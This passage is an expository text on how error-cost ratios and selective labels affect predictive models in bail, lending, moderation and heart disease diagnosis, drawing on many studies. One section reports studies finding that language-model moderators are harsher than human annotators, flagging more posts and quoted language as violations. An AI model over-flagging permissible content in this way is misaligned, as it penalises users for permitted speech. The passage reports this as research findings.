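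Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best matched their ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Goldberg argued that boredom, fatigue and illness make people inconsistent, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. His data support this. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove.

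Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and their models were right 72% of the time. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very skewed distributions, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

These results concern how well people estimate, not how they weigh errors. A correlation doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between two diagnoses, and Goldberg notes that the psychologists' differing assumptions about how common psychosis was could not affect his findings. Bootstrapping is therefore a reason to trust a predicted judge's ranking of defendants more than an individual judge's, but not a reason to trust the predicted judge's threshold.

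### Outcomes

A model trained on outcomes predicts what the defendant will do, so the judges' thresholds are no longer in the label, though they still determine which outcomes exist. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their main model this way and measured error with log loss, which is very large for confident wrong predictions. For a predicted probability m of failing to appear, the loss is −log(m) if the defendant fails to appear and −log(1 − m) if the defendant comes to court.

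Suppose 100 released defendants look identical on file and 30 of them fail to appear. The model has to give all of them the same m, and the average loss is

−0.3 × log(m) − 0.7 × log(1 − m)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.3 / m = 0.7 / (1 − m), so the best prediction is m = 0.3, the actual failure rate. The costs F and M don't appear in the calculation, so a judge with a 10:1 cost ratio and a judge with a 1:10 ratio could both use this 30% estimate, although the first would release all 100 people and the second would detain them.

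Log loss does contain cost ratios in a subtler sense. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) presents an old result that log loss adds up the costs of the decisions people would make with the model at every cost share c, with weight 1 / (c × (1 − c)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the general version to Schervish in 1989. The weight is the same for c and 1 − c, so it favours neither kind of error. It is much larger when c is near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Every tenfold step in the cost ratio gets the same total weight, so the range from 10:1 to 100:1 counts as much as the range from 1:1 to 10:1.

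If the model is flexible enough to match the true probabilities, none of this matters, because true probabilities lead to the best decisions at every c. It matters when the model is too simple. For example, if risk falls steeply with age and then levels off, a straight-line model will be wrong at some ages, and which ages it should fit best depends on the threshold people will use. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows more generally that when no setting of the model matches the true probabilities, the best setting varies with the cost ratio, and fitting first and applying a threshold afterwards isn't optimal.

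The cost ratio affects a decision aid mainly through the threshold that turns a probability into a recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues call the choice of threshold "a normative matter" and simulate several for a system that warns judges who are about to release a high-risk defendant. If judges always obeyed, a warning at a predicted risk of 0.397 would raise the share of defendants in jail by 2.9 percentage points and cut failures to appear by 11.8%. A warning at 0.307 would raise the share by 6.7 points and cut failures by 23.4%. Both versions use the same model, so the choice between them depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court.

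Developers can also build the cost ratio into training, which is what "cost-sensitive learning" usually means. Elkan proved that, for an algorithm with a built-in threshold of 0.5, developers can get a threshold of c by multiplying the weight of every negative example by c / (1 − c), which equals the cost ratio. For 10:1, each defendant who came to court counts ten times. In the group of 100, the 70 who appeared count as 700, and the model's output falls from 30% to 30 / 730, or about 4%. A group with a true risk of 10/11 gets an output of exactly 50%, which matches the built-in threshold.

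The drawback is that the output is no longer a probability. A defendant with a true risk of 95% gets an output of about 66%. A judge who also held a 10:1 ratio and mistook that figure for a probability would compare it with the 91% threshold and release the defendant, so the ratio would count twice. Elkan recommends training on unweighted data and applying the threshold afterwards, partly because he found that reweighting has little effect on some standard methods. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* favours weighting. The two recommendations largely suit different situations. Weighting makes sense for an agency that has settled on one ratio and has an imperfect model, while unweighted probabilities are better when several people with different ratios will use the same model.

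Often nobody chooses a ratio, and the software's default of 1:1 stands. Developers also apply that ratio when they compare models by accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a major machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. More than half the papers at each used it.

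For bail, this default is lenient. Most released defendants in New York came to court, so recommending release for all of them would have been 84.8% accurate. A 0.5 cut-off would therefore detain far fewer people than the judges did.

### Choosing the outcome

The arithmetic of log loss is roughly value-free, but values enter a model trained on outcomes when somebody chooses the outcome, as well as when somebody sets the cut-off. The choice of outcome can matter as much as the cut-off.

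Kleinberg and colleagues trained versions of their model on different outcomes, keeping the release rate at the judges' level. They estimate, using assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done, that detaining people by their risk of failing to appear would reduce rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Detaining the same number by their risk of rearrest for those crimes would reduce these rearrests by 57.3%. The two versions would jail different people because they define a false negative differently. Choosing a value for c can't settle which version is better, because c measures only how bad a false negative is, and someone must first decide what counts as one. New York's bail statute defines this, but elsewhere the decision may be left to whoever builds the model.

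The recorded outcome may also be a poor stand-in for the one people care about. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but its developers trained it on rearrest. Rearrest depends not only on what the person did but also on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

A related problem arises when people use outcomes to evaluate the original decisions. Suppose two defendants both have a 40% risk of failing to appear, and a judge detains one but releases the other, who is the only carer for two small children. Someone looking only at court attendance would call the judge inconsistent. A model that detained the carer and released a defendant with a 35% risk would seem better, although the judge had a good reason to release the carer. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted payoff bias for this mistake of treating the predicted outcome as the only thing that mattered. It can occur even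 when the predictions are perfect, unlike the better-known omitted variable bias, in which a missing factor distorts an estimate.

The researchers chose bail largely because judges' unrecorded aims are less of a problem there. A sentencing judge has to consider the risk of reoffending, but also deterrence, retribution and the offender's remorse, which nobody records. A model could predict reoffending much better than the judge and still produce worse sentences. In a bail hearing, the judge's legal task is to make a forecast, so the judge has fewer other possible aims, and researchers can check some of them.

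The most obvious candidates were danger to the public and racial equity. Detaining people by their risk of failing to appear, without changing the release rate, would also reduce rearrests by 11.1% overall and by 15% for violent crimes. The black and Hispanic share of the jail population would rise slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but the researchers could prevent any increase with almost no loss of performance.

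Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they turned instead to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the advice. This is the weakest of their checks, because a judge might give up other goals to follow an official guideline that offers protection from blame if something goes wrong.

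Two of the five researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan, later put the general problem more strongly in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), writing that the outcomes developers give to algorithms often represent judges' goals poorly. They blame poor design choices and think better ones are possible. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that introducing a prediction system is itself a policy intervention, because it changes how officials decide. Even so, judges who disagree about error costs can use the same probability estimate if the model is accurate and everyone knows which event it predicts, though they can't assume that event was the right one to predict.

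### Labels made for the purpose

Some decisions have no later outcome to predict. Nothing that happens after a post goes online proves that it broke a platform's rules, so developers pay people to label examples. Developers can ask them whether a post contains things the rules forbid, such as obscene language, or whether it breaks the rules. If the rule simply bans obscene language, the two questions should get the same answer.

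Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same items differently when asked about their features than when asked whether they break a rule. They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's pet policy and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. The pet policy, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. For each rule, they collected 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present without knowing about the rule, and the researchers counted a person's answers as a violation if they included at least one feature. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the photo or comment broke it, and then marked the features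 that justified their answer. Nobody took part in both conditions for the same rule.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the figure was 63%.

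Part of the gap could come from the way the researchers combined the answers. If someone has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each of three features, they have a 27% chance of making at least one wrong tick, and one is enough to create a violation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the normative condition also reported 11 of the study's 12 individual features less often. Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because a significant gap remained in a third condition, where the researchers told people what the description was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office or school.

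The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against new normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels had more false positives for all four rules. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, switching a small model to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels raised it by 2.1%.

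These models are too harsh only if the normative labels are the right standard. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should judge a rule directly or establish the facts first. Still, a platform that trains on factual labels is not applying its rules as people would, even if it tells users that it is. The researchers suspect that training on factual labels is standard, since these labels are cheap and reusable, but companies disclose too little to confirm it.

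They suggest that people may weigh the two errors equally when describing but give false positives more weight when judging, because a mistaken finding of violation may harm someone. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If the labeller weighs the errors equally (a 1:1 ratio), the threshold is 50% and the dog is labelled large. If false positives get twice the weight (a 2:1 ratio), the threshold is 67% and the labeller finds no violation. If this explanation is right, a developer who collects factual labels has chosen a 1:1 ratio without knowing it.

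The experiment doesn't establish this, because people may also understand a word differently when it appears in a rule. A big, placid dog may not seem "large" to someone thinking about why a landlord would ban large dogs. Varying the penalty could separate the explanations. If the labellers are weighing consequences, they should find fewer violations when the tenant faces eviction than when the tenant gets a warning letter.

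Developers now often use language models to make these judgments, and several recent studies find that the models are similarly harsh. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models given only brief descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged more posts from the social network Bluesky than human annotators did. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) finds that models often flag joking or quoted language as unsafe when the criterion concerns wording. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two language models judged whether responses fitted a documented cultural norm. One was stricter than the human annotators in 13 of the 15 cases where they disagreed, and the other in 12 of 14.

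These numbers are small in the last study, and none of the three compares factual with normative training labels, so the cause may be different. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgments of rule violations follow human ones fairly closely and respond to a rule's purpose as well as its text, which is evidence that the models don't just match features to rules. In the Bluesky study, more detailed rules brought the models closer to human flagging rates, which suggests that some of the harshness came from vague instructions. Better instructions may not remove all of it, since a model could understand a rule perfectly and still lack a person's reluctance to find a violation in a close case.

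## What is lost when rejected cases have no outcome

Gaps in court data do more damage than random gaps would because they result from judges' decisions. If a clerk accidentally lost one bail file in five, the other files would still give roughly the right rate of failure to appear. But when a judge jails one defendant in five, the missing outcomes belong to the people the judge thought most likely to fail to appear, possibly because of something nobody wrote down.

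### A warning sign that only the judge sees

Suppose 100 young defendants look identical on file. In court, 20 of them show a warning sign, such as a remark about leaving town. If released, 80% of those 20 would fail to appear, compared with 10% of the other 80. The judge detains everyone who shows the sign and releases everyone else.

The court then has outcomes for 80 people, of whom 8 failed to appear, a rate of 10%. If the judge had released all 100, another 16 would have failed, for a rate of 24%. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give the general relationship:

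true rate = released rate + share detained × (detained rate − released rate)

Here that is 10% + 0.2 × (80% − 10%) = 24%. The detained rate appears in no record.

Suppose the cost share c is 0.2, so a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention. A model trained on the released defendants gives all 100 a risk of 10%, which is below the 20% threshold, and recommends releasing them all. The true rate of 24% is above the threshold, so a decision maker who can't see the sign should detain them all. In the table, each needless detention counts as 0.2 and each missed court date as 0.8.

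| Who decides | Needless detentions | Missed court dates | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, who sees the sign | 4 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Model using the recorded 10% (releases all) | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Model using the true 24% (detains all) | 76 | 0 | 15.2 |

The usual way of testing a model wouldn't reveal the problem. A developer who set aside some of the released defendants as a test would find that the model predicted a 10% failure rate and that 10% failed. More data from the same judge would give the same result. Even with the estimate corrected, the model isn't a good replacement for this judge, because its errors do twice as much total harm as the judge's.

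The records also become more misleading as the judge becomes more perceptive. If the sign meant nothing, the judge would in effect be detaining people at random, and the released defendants would fail at the true rate. Real judges are probably less perceptive than this one, but we can't tell by how much from a single judge's records.

### Filling the gap from similar cases

The crudest remedy, called the "known good-bad" approach, is to ignore the rejected cases. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve can be highly misleading.

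Imputation, which lenders call reject inference, fills in each missing outcome with a prediction based on similar released cases. In the example, it gives each of the 20 detained defendants a 10% risk. That adds 2 expected failures to the 8 observed ones, so the estimate for the group is still 10%. Reweighting gives more weight to released cases that were less likely to be released. The judge released 80% of this group, so each released defendant counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people. The 8 failures then count as 10 out of 100, which is also 10%.

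Both methods assume that released and detained people with the same file would fail at the same rate. They correct for differences that the file records. If judges detain young defendants more often than older ones, for example, the released group is older than defendants as a whole, and reweighting restores the right mix of ages. But neither method can correct for differences missing from the file, such as a remark that the clerk didn't write down.

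Reweighting also works only if judges release some defendants of every kind. A released defendant who had a 1% chance of release counts as 100 people, which makes the estimate very unstable, and if the chance is zero, no weight can be calculated. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that such cases are common. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. In the earlier example, even recording the warning sign wouldn't make reweighting work, because the judge released nobody who showed it.

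Lending has the same problem. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studied 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub from 2012. Of these, 180,903 had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of those applicants got a loan. A model can still estimate their default risk, but only by extrapolating from borrowers with higher scores.

Hidden information can also reverse a model's ranking, giving the lowest scores to the people in the most danger. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this reversal in models trained to detect heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked artery with catheterisation, an invasive test, so the training labels exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

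In this case the hidden sign brings sick people into the data instead of keeping them out. A patient with an alarming ECG is likely to get the test even without other signs. A patient with a normal ECG gets it mainly when something else, such as the symptoms, worries the doctor, and many of those patients turn out to be ill. A model trained on tested patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of illness.

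Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterised emergency patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on catheterised patients. On patients who had no cardiac test, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days, worse than guessing.

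Nobody knows which untested patients had a blocked artery, so a different outcome was used for them, and this might explain part of the drop. But that outcome was predictable from an ECG, since models trained to recognise heart attacks, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients.

Another Chongqing model, trained to recognise unstable angina, scored only 0.310. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to selective testing, because the ECG can be normal in unstable angina. The training data may instead explain some of the low score. The patients without unstable angina included those with heart attacks, so the model could have learned to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina.

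Their simulation isolates the mechanism better. Reweighting by the ECG alone didn't prevent the reversal, but using each patient's true chance of being tested, which accounts for the doctor's private information, restored a useful ranking. Nobody knows those chances outside a simulation.

### Working out what the records allow

Another option is to find every rate that fits the records instead of a single estimate. In the bail example, the released defendants account for 8 failures, and the 20 detained ones could have added between 0 and 20, so the rate for the group is between 8% and 28%. This range is the identified set, meaning all the values that fit the data and the stated assumptions. With no assumptions about the judge, as here, the range is as wide as the share detained. In New York as a whole, judges released 73.6% of defendants and 15.2% of those failed to appear, so the range is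 about 11% to 38%.

Such a wide range can still be useful, depending on c. Someone who must treat the 100 young defendants alike should release them all if c is above 0.28 and detain them all if it is 0.08 or less, whatever the missing outcomes are. People with a 10:1 or a 1:1 cost ratio can therefore agree to release this group without more information. The missing outcomes matter only to people who think a missed court date is between about 2.6 and 11.5 times as bad as a needless detention.

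At c = 0.2, the records don't determine which decision is better. A common fallback is to choose the action with the less bad worst case. Releasing everyone has an error cost of at most 28 × 0.8 = 22.4, while detaining everyone has an error cost of at most 92 × 0.2 = 18.4, so this rule detains all 100. Using it amounts to assuming that the group's failure rate is about 23%, well above the middle of the range. Here the rule resolves the doubt about the unknown outcomes against the defendants, although it may sound neutral.

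Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how much detained and released people with the same file can differ. An analyst might assume that the detained defendants would fail at one to three times the released rate. Their failure rate would then be 10% to 30%, and the whole group's would be 10% to 14%. At c = 0.2, the analyst would confidently release everyone, but would be wrong because the true multiple is eight.

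The method is more useful in reverse, starting from a rate and working out what assumption it requires. The group's rate reaches 20% only if the detained defendants are at least six times as likely to fail as the released ones. The records can't show whether a judge in a short hearing can pick out people that much riskier than others with the same file, but people who know the court can at least argue about it.

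Rambachan and colleagues tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, and found that different assumptions considerably changed who counted as low risk. When they ignored hidden information, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They show how to calculate how much hidden information would make this difference disappear.

The limits can also come from other data. A lender may know whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card, which helps if card defaults are as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones. In courts, researchers can use differences between strict and lenient judges.

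More records of the same kind don't remove this uncertainty. Mansouri shows this for tail risk, the average loss over a model's worst predictions (the worst 5%, say). In simulations, going from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the range from 0.614 to 0.147, but the missing outcomes accounted for 0.095 of the width throughout.

The missing outcomes can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models on the loans that LendingClub issued, and the one that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk. When he estimated tail risk for all applicants, that model had the highest, even when he assumed no hidden differences between accepted and rejected people. Those estimates extrapolate to people with low credit scores, so they are better evidence that the ranking is fragile than that the new ranking is right.

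Recovering a few well-chosen outcomes helps much more than adding cases. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid more than half of the outcomes, and revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Revealing those that could most affect the tail risk removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for random ones. A hospital could use this to decide which patients to trace after they went elsewhere for treatment. This approach doesn't help with bail, because there is no record anywhere of whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

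Mansouri limits hidden differences in odds, not probabilities, so his figures and those of Rambachan and colleagues aren't interchangeable. Going from 10% to 80% multiplies the probability by 8 but the odds by 36.

Sometimes the range is enough to show that a rule should be replaced. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier between accuracy and fairness, which is the set of rules that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. To test whether an existing rule could be on the frontier, they assume it was right in every case where the outcome is missing. If another rule is still more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct such a rule when one exists.

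This result is impressive because it assumes nothing about how the judges chose, but its scope is narrow. Its measure of accuracy suits only someone who considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, and it measures fairness by whether each group faces the action equally often. The result also requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of case. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu, Molinari and Velez rely on the assumptions behind reweighting.

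### Treating agreement among experts as an outcome

When judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest accepting the judges' assessment. They first use a model to predict the experts' decisions. If a case has less than a 5% predicted chance of receiving the decision that would reveal an outcome, such as release, they record the experts' presumed prediction as the outcome. They then reweight the remaining cases as before. The key assumption is that experts who agree are probably right.

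If the clerk had recorded the warning sign, this method would label all 20 detained defendants as failures, although only 16 would have failed. The group's estimated failure rate would be 28%, the top of the worst-case range.

The error can be much larger, because a detention shows only that the judge put the risk at or above c. Suppose every judge in a courthouse has a 1:10 cost ratio and so detains anyone with a risk above about 9%. They would detain all defendants with a 12% risk, and the method would label them all failures, although 88% would have come to court. A model trained on these labels would give such people a risk near 100%, so its supposed predictions of outcomes would also reflect the judges' cost share. A user with a 10:1 ratio would then detain them too, believing that their risk exceeded the 91% threshold for that ratio.

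De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on a more favourable problem, calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decide whether to investigate a family, and the recorded outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from the home within two years. Investigation is the adverse action, and the outcome is missing when workers do not investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect workers to investigate on slight suspicion. If so, workers will all dismiss the same kind of call only when the risk is very low, and treating those calls as harmless is fairly safe. With a similarly low threshold for detention, unanimous decisions to detain would be uninformative, because people would agree to detain even when the risk was slight.

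The method made little difference to performance on the real calls, partly because few of them had been confidently dismissed. It helped much more on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built its outcomes so that the confident dismissals were correct.

Most files contain only one expert's decision, so agreement is hard to see. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it by measuring how strongly each expert's past decisions influence a model's prediction. They count a confident prediction as agreement if it depends on many experts rather than one or two. Their method improved precision for high-risk calls that the removal label doesn't fully capture, since a child can be at risk without needing to leave home. They warn that experts may agree because they share a bias or a false belief, and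 that the data alone can't rule this out.

Asking experts for a probability instead of a decision should keep their view of error costs out of the label. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for patients left unresponsive by a cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Withdrawal of life support or another terminal event hid the outcome for 1,429 of 2,497 patients. Three to five experts reviewed each of those cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

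Shen and colleagues then trained models that gave these estimates different weights. One model gave them no weight and another gave them a lot, but both ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the patients without known outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

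The second model agreed with the experts but was much less accurate on the known cases. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model. Predicting 50% for everybody would have scored 0.25. No one can check which model was more accurate for the patients whose outcomes are unknown, and the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

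### Retraining and random release

Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines its own future training data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) illustrate the danger with a simple case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Every loan applicant would repay, but the lender starts with a model that slightly favours one type of applicant, 10% of the total, and lends only to that type. They all repay, and the lender never discovers that the other 90% would have repaid too, so retraining makes the preference as strong as the model allows. If the lender had seen outcomes for everyone, retraining would have removed the preference.

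Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model, but in practice people may, for instance when a loan improves or damages a borrower's credit score. Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining on the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. They prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the one that retraining on full data would eventually produce, provided the population doesn't react too strongly. In their simulated loan market, their method came closer to that model than the other methods that lacked full data.

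To make that distance small, they need to know how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. They can't learn this from accepted cases alone when a fixed cutoff decides who gets a loan. In one experiment, they estimate it from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

Missing outcomes also make fairness hard to check. One standard compares, across groups, the share of people able to repay who get a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that this comparison always looks perfect if it includes only accepted applicants, since all of them got a loan. Predicting the missing outcomes leaves an error in each group's estimated repayment rate, equal to the rejection rate times the average prediction error among the rejected. In the bail example, the corresponding error is 0.2 × 70, or 14 percentage points. A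 policy can therefore seem to become fairer just because the errors in two groups offset each other. Valdrighi and colleagues cite Kilbertus and colleagues (2020), who concluded that decision makers need to accept some people at random.

For bail, this would mean releasing some of the defendants whom judges want to detain. Suppose a court sees 1,000 young defendants like those in the example, and a lottery frees 40 of the 200 who show the warning sign. About 32 would miss court. The failure rate among those the judge detains would be between about 65% and 90%, with 95% confidence. If the 10% rate among the others is accurate, the rate for the whole group is between about 21% and 26%, which settles the decision at c = 0.2.

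The harm from the 32 missed court dates would be 25.6 on the same scale as before. Detaining all 40 people would have caused a harm of 1.6, because 8 of them would have come to court anyway. The difference is equivalent to 120 needless detentions. If some of those released commit crimes, the victims will be people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. A lender running a similar experiment mostly risks its own money, although borrowers who default also suffer.

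Defendants who lose a lottery for release could complain that they are in jail while someone just like them went home. This objection is weaker in a court that already assigns cases at random to strict and lenient judges. For the child maltreatment hotline, the lottery would instead have to send investigators to families whom no worker suspects.

A court could reduce the harm by limiting the lottery to defendants close to the threshold, where the judge is nearly indifferent between release and detention. But it would then learn nothing about people far above the threshold, such as those with the warning sign.

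People will also disagree about whether random release is a sacrifice. By Stevenson and Mayson's survey figures, detaining people to prevent crime usually does more harm than it prevents, so releasing some of them by lottery would be an improvement even if nobody recorded the results. A judge who thinks a missed court date is ten times as bad as a needless detention would consider the lottery reckless.

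## Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and those judges differ in leniency, which is the share of comparable cases in which a decision maker takes no adverse action. Some defendants therefore go home only because they came before a lenient judge, and the court then records what they do. A study that uses near-random assignment in this way has a leniency design.

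Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, explain that a supervising judge in each of New York City's five county courthouses schedules the bail judges for day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads the waiting cases evenly across the open courtrooms. Most defendants see a judge soon after their arrest, so police, prosecutors and defence lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case, let alone choose one.

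### What the comparison assumes

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases randomly assigned from the same pool. Both will see roughly the same number of people who would fail to appear if released, including people whose warning signs nobody wrote down. Comparing similar files can't ensure that balance. If the two judges' results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the judges.

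In New York, assignment is close to random only within a shift. Judges can ask for particular days, and the people arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare judges who worked in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, in the same month. They also checked whether the recorded characteristics of defendants differed between lenient and strict judges. Most differences were small. Random assignment would produce combined differences at least that large about 30% of the time for white defendants and 10% of the time for black defendants. The results are therefore consistent with random assignment, though less clearly for black defendants, and the check covers only what the court records.

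The design also assumes that leniency affects outcomes only through the decision. A judge who gives every released defendant a stern warning might get better attendance from the same people, and would then wrongly appear to be good at choosing whom to release. Nobody can test this assumption directly. Arnold and colleagues find it reasonable for bail, because bail judges make only one decision and other officials handle the rest of the case. They also cite two studies from a similar setting that found the bail amount had no separate effect on what defendants did.

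Many leniency designs also assume monotonicity, meaning that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. Monotonicity can fail when judges differ in skill, because a strict but perceptive judge may release someone whom a lenient colleague would misjudge and detain. Several of the comparisons below work without this assumption.

### Contraction

Kleinberg and colleagues used the rota to compare a model with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. Their method, which they named contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*, starts with the people a lenient judge released. The researchers use the model to choose some of them to detain, then compare the result with a strict judge's.

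Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 fail to appear. A strict judge with a comparable caseload releases 80, and 14 of them fail to appear. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by predicted risk. The court knows that 6 of the riskiest 10 failed to appear, because the lenient judge released them. Detaining those 10 would have left 80 released defendants and 12 failures.

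| Per 100 cases | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Lenient judge, then model | 80 | 12 | 15% |

Every outcome in the table comes from a court record. The strict judge's decisions put the same number of people in jail as the model's, but the model's result in two fewer missed court dates.

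We need monotonicity only to say who the strict judge's extra detainees were, not to compare 12 failures with 14. If it holds, they were ten people whom the lenient judge would have released, four of whom would have failed to appear. If it doesn't, the strict judge may have jailed fifteen people whom the lenient judge would have released and released five whom the lenient judge would have jailed. Ten and four would then be net changes, not counts of a particular group.

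The 12 failures also result from both the judge's decisions and the model's, because the lenient judge had already removed ten people before the model was applied. If lenient judges were unusually good at spotting the worst risks, we would be crediting the model with their work. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this possibility.

Contraction can't test what would happen if the model released people whom every judge detains. The model might rate three of the lenient judge's ten detainees as safe, but the court has no outcomes for them. The method can only shrink a released group, so it tests only systems that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge. This is a serious limit for anyone who thinks, as Stevenson and Mayson do, that courts jail far too many people, because contraction leaves out the people they most want to know about.

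*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) mentions a 2022 study by Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi that extended the method from bail to immigration detention. The study could compare prisons with different release rates because detainees were assigned to them nearly at random.

### What strict judges in New York did

New York's judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have had a very high threshold for detaining someone, or they may not have realised how risky these defendants were. Comparing lenient and strict judges helps to separate the two explanations.

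Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into five groups by leniency. They compared the groups within 577 combinations of courthouse, month and day of the week that had at least five judges each. An average combination had 909 cases and 12.9 judges. If judges ranked defendants as the model did and differed only in their thresholds, a stricter judge's extra detainees would be the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only 33.2% of them came from there. The stricter groups showed similar patterns.

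Detaining someone with a low predicted risk may not be a mistake, since the judge may have noticed something that the file omits. If so, the strict judges' choices should have prevented at least as many failures to appear as detaining people in order of predicted risk, but they prevented fewer. On average, the stricter groups jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. Detaining people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 6.3 points more in jail, and a 32.9% reduction with the full 13.0 points.

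The study is better known for a larger simulation, in which the model decides every case and therefore releases some people whom the judges jailed. At the judges' release rate, failures to appear would fall by about 25%. Alternatively, the model could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures. (The researchers call these failures "crime" for convenience, so summaries of the study often give the impression that the 25% refers to new offences.)

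This simulation relies on imputation, so its figures are too optimistic if judges jailed the riskier of two people with the same file. Kleinberg and colleagues report qualitatively similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges saw.

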